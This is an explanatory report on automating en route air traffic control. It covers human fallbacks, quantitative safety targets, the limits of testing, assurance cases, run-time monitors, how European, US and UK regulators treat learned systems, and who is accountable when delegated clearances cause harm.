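Rotating controllers between monitoring and manual work would limit the time they spend watching a machine. The evidence for rotation is indirect. Time at the workstation affects vigilance, and manual work provides practice. A more ambitious scheme would change the amount of automation when a controller became tired or inattentive. But it is unclear what should trigger the change, because the effects of fatigue and trust that Griffiths and colleagues found differed from those in their previous experiment.

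Sensors that measure brain activity or eye movements might detect a lapse in attention directly. A review by Aich and colleagues lists a workload detector that was right 75% of the time in a simulator study of 12 people. If a vigilance detector correctly classified 75% of both attentive and inattentive periods, and controllers were inattentive 5% of the time, only about 14% of its alarms would be correct. The review concludes that a large gap remains between laboratory results and tools that a control room could use.

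Rehearsing failures gives controllers practice they would rarely get at work. If a machine overlooks a conflict once in 500 hours, a controller who works 1,200 hours a year will meet two or three such failures a year. A monthly simulator session with three hidden failures would add 36. The Tupolev crew's lack of TCAS practice before Überlingen shows the danger of meeting contradictory instructions for the first time in flight. Rehearsals would also let a centre measure how often its controllers catch a failure, though the result would probably be too optimistic because people in a simulator expect trouble.

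A slower handover gives the controller time to understand each flight. The machine could transfer 15 aircraft one at a time, at 30 seconds each, in seven and a half minutes. It can do this when it has reached its limits but is still running, though not after a crash.

The best protection against a system crash is a fallback that needs no immediate human action. If every clearance keeps aircraft separated for ten minutes without another message, the controller has ten minutes to take over, even if the system stops without warning. This is ensured separation for a fixed time, like the 15-minute check in Mallard's design. It makes some flights less efficient and may reduce the number of aircraft the sector can handle.

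This remedy is more promising than the others because it does not depend on anyone's vigilance. Designers still have to show that they can achieve it, and Hawk's designers did not do so in its exam. An independent short-range program like TSAFE could cover some of the failures.

### When a person should not be the fallback

Some functions happen too fast for a person to take over. Nobody expects a pilot to work out a resolution advisory by hand if TCAS fails, or to meter fuel into a modern jet engine. Engineers instead give such equipment backups and limit what it can do. Similarly, a controller should not be the fallback for a conflict that will cause a loss of separation within two minutes, because under the time budget the controller would usually act too late.

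On a stronger version of this view, human intervention can make a good machine's results worse. Suppose a machine makes 10,000 decisions, of which 10 are wrong, and a supervisor catches half of the wrong ones. The supervisor also overrides 1% of the good decisions, and a tenth of those overrides cause an error. Supervision then prevents 5 errors and adds about 10. If the machine had made 100 wrong decisions instead, supervision would prevent 50 errors and still add about 10. The value of a human veto therefore falls as the machine improves. Gaube and colleagues accept the underlying point, since synergy, their most demanding standard for oversight, requires people to correct bad outputs and leave good ones alone.

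The main objection is that counting errors treats them all alike. A person who wrongly overrides a turn affects one or two aircraft, but a machine with a wrong wind forecast or a corrupted map may misdirect every aircraft in the sector. People can also recognise a problem that nobody designed for, such as two crews reporting the same strange instruction. The National Research Council's *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998) recommended concentrating on automation that gathers and presents information and helps controllers decide, which would keep them involved enough to recognise such problems.

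These positions conflict less if designers distinguish correcting a single decision from stopping the system. A controller may be too slow to correct a turn one minute before a loss of separation, but can still notice over ten minutes that the system is behaving oddly and withdraw its authority. Here too, stopping the system safely depends on ensured separation.

Other people can supervise the system over longer periods. Gaube and colleagues describe a "systemic" layer of oversight, in which specialists look for patterns across many decisions and redesign or retrain the system. At a control centre, the specialists could replay each night's traffic and count how often separation depended on a later instruction. They would have days to find a fault that a controller might have only seconds to notice, but they could only prevent it from happening again.

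## How could the system be shown to be safe, and who answers for its decisions?

A controller won't catch every error, so a regulator needs evidence that the system rarely makes dangerous ones before letting it issue clearances. The regulator also needs to know who will answer for the errors that remain.

### Safety targets

Safety targets for air traffic services are usually accident rates per flight hour. To choose en route separation minima, ICAO has used a target of 5 fatal accidents per billion flight hours for each direction in which aircraft can come too close: along the track, to the side and vertically. Eurocontrol's safety requirements set a limit of 1.55 per 100 million flight hours for accidents to which ATM directly contributes.

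These targets cover a whole service, including its radars, radios and people, so each component gets only part of the allowance. But most errors in separating aircraft don't end in an accident. The examples below use one dangerous failure per billion hours as a round figure.

Designers can't count on TCAS to help them reach the target, because ICAO excludes collision avoidance when it calculates how safe separation has to be (Wing, Lacher and colleagues, *The Viability of Digital Flight, Part 2*, 2025). The paper also describes a relative target, which would compare the machine's rate of near collisions with the rate under human controllers. This avoids choosing an absolute number but would require first measuring the human rate.

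### Why testing alone is not enough

If a system fails at an average rate of *λ* per hour, its chance of running for *n* hours without failing is e^(−*λn*), which falls to 5% when *λn* is about 3. After *n* hours with no failures, testers can therefore be 95% confident that the true rate is below 3/*n*. To show a rate below one in a billion hours, they would need about 3 billion hours without a failure. If the system failed once during testing, they would need about 4.7 billion hours in total.

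If the 5,500 aircraft in the air over the United States at peak times flew around the clock under the system's control, they would take 62 years to accumulate 3 billion flight hours. Strictly speaking, a change to the software would restart the count.

Simulation is much faster. If a sector held ten aircraft, one copy of Project Bluebird's digital twin, running 1,200 hours of the sector's traffic a day, would add 12,000 flight hours daily. A thousand copies would reach 3 billion flight hours in about eight months. But a perfect record would mainly show that the system works in the simulator.

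The National Research Council committee also doubted that faster computers would solve the problem, because the number of possible situations grows exponentially with the system's complexity. Thirty conditions that can each be present or absent, such as a failed radar or a closed runway, give more than a billion combinations.

### Building a safety argument

Engineers therefore combine tests with other evidence. They can organise this evidence in an assurance case, which the UK CAA recommends for safety requirements. An assurance case starts with a claim, such as "the system is safe enough to separate night traffic", and divides it into smaller claims until evidence can support each one. Keane and colleagues are building an assurance case for the accuracy of the Bluebird digital twin, and they record the assumptions behind each claim so that others can challenge them. They do not yet claim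 the evidence is complete. Weak evidence for any one claim weakens the whole case, and a missing claim is easy to overlook.

#### Hazard analysis

Many of the claims come from hazard analysis, in which engineers list what could go wrong, judge how bad each outcome would be, and work out which failures would have to coincide to cause it. Suppose the system chooses a dangerous turn once in 1,000 hours, a separate check misses one such turn in 1,000, and the controller misses half of those that remain. If these failures are independent, a dangerous turn reaches an aircraft uncorrected about once in 2 million hours. That is 500 times more often than the target allows, so the design needs another layer of protection.

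Dividing the problem this way makes testing practical. If the check catches every one of about 3,000 dangerous turns in testing, testers can conclude with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than one in 1,000. But this calculation assumes that failures are independent, and it leaves out any hazard that nobody thought of.

#### Formal proof

A formal proof covers every case within its assumptions. Suppose a program approves a manoeuvre only if it predicts that two aircraft will stay at least 6 miles apart. If each predicted position is wrong by at most half a mile, the aircraft must stay at least 6 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 5 miles apart. Testing could not establish this for every possible pair of paths.

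However, if spoofing shifts one aircraft's reported position by 2 miles, the two might be only 3.5 miles apart. The proof would still be mathematically correct, but one of its assumptions would be false. Proof is best suited to small components with exact rules, such as a program that blocks turns of more than 20 degrees. Good control of a busy sector is much harder to specify in full, let alone prove.

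#### Assurance of data and learning

Developers of conventional safety-critical software trace each requirement down to the code that fulfils it. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) explains why this doesn't work for a neural network. Nobody can derive the network's thousands of numerical weights from a requirement such as "keep aircraft 5 miles apart", or explain which requirement a particular weight serves. Engineers also struggle to list the network's failure modes, because they may not be able to identify its abnormal behaviour in advance.

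EASA (2026) therefore wants evidence about the data and the learning process as well as the finished model. Developers should show how they selected and labelled the data, whether the data represents the conditions the system will work in, and whether the model performs well on new or slightly altered inputs.

Representative data can still contain too few rare events. If testers run a trained model for 3,000 hours without a dangerous failure, the result suggests a failure rate below one per 1,000 hours. But if only 1% of those hours had thunderstorms, the model was tested in storms for just 30 hours, and its failure rate in storms could be as high as one per 10 hours. Testers can add more storms if they realise that storms matter, but they may not think to test an odd combination of wind and airline schedule.

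How a system can be shown to be safe also depends on whether its model keeps learning. The FAA distinguishes "learned" AI, which developers freeze before use, from "learning" AI, which changes while it operates. Testers can examine a frozen model, but they can't test every future version of one that keeps learning, so they would have to assure the way it learns. The National Academies committee found that current methods would require developers to lock an adaptive system after training, which removes the adaptability that made it attractive. A locked system can also still respond differently to identical inputs.

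#### Staged introduction and monitoring in service

The FAA wants to gain experience first where a failure would do less harm, for example in experimental aircraft, small drones and less critical functions. In ATM, the system could start with night traffic, but evidence would accumulate slowly. If it controlled one sector for two hours every night, a year without a dangerous failure would show only that such failures probably happen less than once in 240 hours. A good record at night would also be weak evidence of how the system would handle midday storms.

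Monitoring in service can detect a decline in performance by counting events that are more common than accidents. Suppose ten sectors, each open 16 hours a day, record one failure to ensure separation per 200 sector-hours, or about 24 a month. If an update doubled the rate, the next month's count would be about 48, nearly five standard deviations above normal. The provider would notice, but only after about 24 extra failures. If developers released a new version every week, each version would have only a week's record. The FAA expects each new version of a learned system to pass safety assurance before use.

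### An independent run-time monitor

A run-time monitor is a separate program that checks the main program's decisions as it makes them. It could work like this:

1. The main program proposes a clearance.
2. The monitor compares it with the system's authority limit and runs its own conflict check.
3. If the clearance passes, the monitor lets it through to the aircraft. Otherwise, the monitor blocks it, and the main program may propose another.
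4. If the main program fails several checks or stops responding, the monitor withdraws its authority, alerts the controller and starts a simpler fallback program.

This design is attractive because the monitor can be small enough for engineers to prove much of it correct, even if the main program is a neural network that nobody fully understands. Besides blocking bad clearances, the monitor must look for conflicts itself and start the fallback when one remains unresolved, because the main program proposes nothing when it misses a conflict.

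The FAA lists three open questions about such designs: whether engineers designed the monitor's model correctly, why the fallback shouldn't be used all the time if it can guarantee safety, and how confident anyone can be in that guarantee.

The usual answer to the second question is that the fallback is less efficient. For example, it might give every aircraft its own level. There are 16 levels 1,000 feet apart between 25,000 and 40,000 feet, so this could work for eight aircraft if they can reach their levels safely, but not for 20. The provider would have to cap traffic at what the fallback can handle, as with a human fallback.

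The monitor must also act while the fallback can still find a solution. In Erzberger and Heere's case, a gentle turn still worked 73 seconds before separation would be lost. If detecting the problem takes a 12-second radar update, the voice message takes 8 seconds and the crew takes 20 seconds to respond, the monitor has to step in at least 113 seconds before the loss. An earlier trigger gives more margin but interrupts the main program more often when nothing is wrong.

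#### When the main program and the monitor share a flaw

As with TSAFE and the Autoresolver, if the monitor and the main program shared position data, false data would cause errors in both, so the monitor needs at least one independent source. The fallback also needs data that stay reliable after the main program's data become unreliable.

Even a small overlap between what causes the main program to fail and what causes its monitor to fail can account for most of the risk. Suppose the main program makes a dangerous error once in 100,000 hours, and the monitor and fallback fail to contain one such error in 10,000. If the failures are independent, an uncontained error occurs about once every billion hours. But if 1% of the main program's errors come from something that also defeats the monitor, such as a corrupted map, one occurs about every 10 million hours, 100 times as often. Improving the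 monitor would hardly reduce that rate unless the improvement removed the shared cause.

NERL's primary and backup systems ran identical software in 2023, so the same flight plan stopped both. Using different teams, methods and data reduces this risk, but two teams can still misunderstand the same requirement. The safety argument should therefore include a search for shared causes of failure and not rely on the assumption that two programs are independent.

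### What regulators allow

#### Europe

European rules already cover ATM equipment, whether or not it uses AI. Under a 2023 regulation, EASA certifies ground equipment that supports communication between controllers and pilots or the separation of aircraft. For many other systems, such as radars and navigation aids, an approved manufacturer declares that the design complies. A separate regulation requires air traffic providers to assess the safety of a change before they put it into service. EASA says its work on AI may affect these and other regulations.

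In November 2025 EASA proposed its first detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, in response to the European Union's AI Act. The specifications cover Levels 1 and 2 on EASA's scale, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. A second proposal, planned for 2026, would apply them to each area of aviation. *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025) reported that the framework also allows "controlled experimentation with AI in lower-risk areas". EASA's summary of its work in September 2026 mentioned the first proposal but not the second.

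In June, EASA (2026) released a proposed third issue of its AI concept paper, which extends its guidance to more techniques and to Level 3. The paper is guidance for exploring future rules, and the proposal was open for comment until 12 August.

A system that turns an aircraft unless the controller objects would be at Level 2, so the proposed specifications could cover it if it used a permitted kind of learning. They would not cover Project Bluebird's reinforcement-learning system, even if its developers froze it. ARGOS's most automated mode would probably be at Level 3, because a controller would step in only after an alert.

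#### The United States

The FAA's roadmap is a plan for assuring AI in aircraft. It does not set rules for control centres, and it excludes the use of AI to make airspace more efficient. The FAA intends to approve learned systems project by project, starting with less critical functions. In 2024 it thought internationally agreed methods for highly critical learned systems might be possible between 2027 and 2029. It expected systems that learn in service to remain a research topic for more than three years.

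*Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems*, a US report published in June 2026, reported that it was still unclear how to certify such systems with confidence.

On the ground, the FAA would be both the regulator and the user of an automated controller. In August, the U.S. Department of Transportation (2026) issued a policy on the internal use of AI that applies to the FAA. The FAA's current plans avoid the hardest questions. A participant in its air traffic AI project said the project was not focused on "safety critical functions" (Ogozalek and Pawlyk, 2026).

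#### The United Kingdom

Keane and colleagues report that the CAA had issued draft guidance by January 2026, and they expected it to align with EASA's. They place Project Bluebird's agents between EASA's Levels 2 and 3 because the agents choose and carry out actions and a human may be able to override them. Draft guidance doesn't authorise such an agent, so NATS would have to persuade the CAA with evidence for the specific use.

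| Document | Kinds of learning | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| EASA's proposed specifications | Supervised learning, from labelled examples, and unsupervised learning, which finds patterns without labels; reinforcement learning and generative AI to follow | Levels 1 and 2: assistance, and automatic action under human oversight |
| EASA's proposed concept paper | Adds reinforcement learning and symbolic AI, which uses explicit rules or knowledge | Adds Level 3, with a remote human or none |
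| FAA's roadmap, for aircraft | Learned systems, project by project; learning in service left to research | No fixed level; less critical functions first |
| UK CAA's draft guidance | No binding list | No general approval for an automated controller |

None of these documents gives general permission for a system that learns while separating airliners.

### Who is accountable, and to whom?

Even after a regulator accepts the evidence and certifies the system, someone still has to answer for what it does. Lacher and colleagues hold that people can delegate authority and responsibility to a machine, but not accountability. They ask who is accountable, to whom, and for what.

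They apply these questions to NASA's Digital Flight concept, in which software run by aircraft operators keeps their aircraft separated, with no pilot or controller as a backup. Their answer to "who" is mainly the operator, the organisation that controls the flight. It would be explicitly accountable to the regulator, under written rules with formal consequences, and implicitly accountable to other operators and the air traffic provider, which rely on it to follow shared practices. A company that supplies traffic information might answer both to the regulator and to the operator that hired it.

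Aircraft maintenance already works in a similar way. The mechanic answers for the repair, and the airline for hiring and training competent staff. The pilot answers for checking that a licensed mechanic has signed the record, but doesn't inspect the repair.

Lacher and colleagues accept that accountability among people is often vague, because investigators can usually sort it out after an accident, but they expect the public to tolerate vagueness less when technology fails. This is a good reason to settle who is accountable before a machine starts work. For a ground-based system, the air traffic provider would naturally take the place of the operator, because it decides whether to use the system and under what conditions.

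### Accountable for what?

Wing and colleagues answer the third question with Required Conflict Management Performance (RCMP), modelled on existing navigation standards, which state how accurately an aircraft can follow a path. An approval for "RCMP 2" would let an operator fly its aircraft as close as 2 nautical miles to others, because the regulator had accepted that the operator's whole system was good enough. That system includes navigation, surveillance, communications, information services, the separation software and any remote-control link.

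If an RCMP 1 aircraft met an RCMP 2 aircraft, they would normally stay 2 miles apart, the larger of the two values. Aircraft that could coordinate directly might later be allowed to use the smaller value, unless the larger one was set by uncertainty about their positions. Near an airliner that a controller was separating from other traffic, both aircraft would have to keep the usual minimum, which is 5 miles en route, whatever their RCMP values.

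The main advantage is that operators could start with large separation distances and reduce them as evidence accumulated. A less accurate system could still be approved if it kept aircraft farther apart. Wing and colleagues think the same measure could apply to centrally provided separation, so a control centre might one day have an RCMP value too.

The proposal still lacks the numbers it needs to be a safety standard. Wing and colleagues leave the acceptable collision risk to regulators and don't calculate how each part of the system affects it. They suggest a system might have to respect its minimum 95% of the time, as in navigation standards, but haven't settled what to count. If the standard were 95% of encounters, a system with 1,000 encounters a day could breach the minimum in 50 of them and still pass. The standard would also need a much stricter limit on severe breaches.

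Larger distances help if a wind forecast is slightly wrong, but not if the software misses a conflict entirely. RCMP would therefore need the same evidence about rare failures as any other safety case.

### When a delegated action causes harm

Suppose a ground system proposes a 15-degree turn and sends it after 30 seconds because the controller hasn't cancelled it. The software has used the wrong climb rate for a third aircraft, so the turn creates a new conflict. TCAS prevents a collision, but the sudden manoeuvre injures a passenger. Four parties might have to answer for what happened.

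| Party | What it controls | What it should answer for |
|---|---|---|
| Air traffic provider | Whether to use the system, its authority, the amount of traffic and the staffing | Whether the whole arrangement was safe, and whether managers acted on earlier warnings |
| Supplier | Design, training data, tests and updates | Whether the product met its specification, and whether the supplier disclosed known weaknesses |
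| Supervising controller | Decisions for which there is enough information and time | Responding to clear alerts, and reporting odd behaviour |
| Aircraft operator | Crew training, aircraft equipment and the data it transmits | Whether the crew and equipment did what the rules required |

The supplier should answer for the error if it had promised accurate climb rates for that type of aircraft. The provider should answer for using the rates if it already knew they were unreliable. The operator would have little to answer for unless its aircraft had transmitted false data or its crew had flown the wrong manoeuvre.

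The FAA and NASA start with different parties when assigning accountability. In its roadmap, the FAA says that AI is "not accountable for anything" and holds the designer and maintainer accountable unless the law assigns responsibility elsewhere. Lacher and colleagues put the operator first. The two positions are compatible if the supplier answers for the product and the operator or provider answers for its use. The hardest case is a product that meets an incomplete specification. The provider should usually answer for the omission, because it accepted the specification and chose how much authority to give the system.

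#### Can the controller fairly be blamed?

However, the controller may become answerable for something they couldn't control. The controller needed 75 seconds in the takeover time budget to notice an alert, understand the traffic and decide what to do. A 30-second veto window is too short for that, so the controller's silence isn't evidence that they approved the turn.

A longer deadline would help only if the system made few proposals. A controller who keeps 30% of each hour in reserve has 18 minutes, enough to check about 14 proposals at 75 seconds each. If the system makes 40 an hour, about 26 go unchecked even if the controller spends the whole reserve checking them.

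The objection is therefore right about this design, though not about delegation in general. Lacher and colleagues want accountability to apply where a person could have affected the outcome. They warn that if designers don't divide a function finely enough, accountability will seem to be shared, which can lead to confusion or scapegoating. EASA similarly warns that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough, and asks regulators to consider whether the human's expected role is realistic.

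A fair test of who should answer for a missed veto is whether the controller received the relevant information, had enough time to use it, and had a working way to intervene. The provider should record all three for every proposal. If any was missing, the provider should be responsible, because it chose the deadline and the controller's workload. If the controller had a clear alert, four minutes to respond and little else to do, it is reasonable to ask why they didn't act.

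This need not excuse inattention, because the controller would still answer for alerts they could have handled and for switching the system on outside its permitted conditions. Aviation's "just culture" treats most honest mistakes as something to learn from, because people who expect punishment stop reporting problems. The rules would have to change along with the technology. If they still made the controller responsible for all separation in the sector, a promise from managers not to blame anyone would offer little protection.

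#### Liability

The courts may divide the blame differently, extending it beyond the controller on duty to managers and the state. After the Überlingen collision, a German court held Germany liable for the Zurich centre's errors because it had let the Swiss provider control part of German airspace without a valid legal basis. The government appealed, and the case ended in a settlement. In 2007 a Swiss court convicted four of the provider's employees, three of them managers, of negligent homicide.

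There is less precedent for a decision made by software. Keane and colleagues reported in January 2026 that the UK Law Commission was examining the law on autonomous flight, particularly liability. A provider and its supplier can agree by contract how to share the cost of a claim, but this would not normally remove an injured passenger's right to sue either of them.
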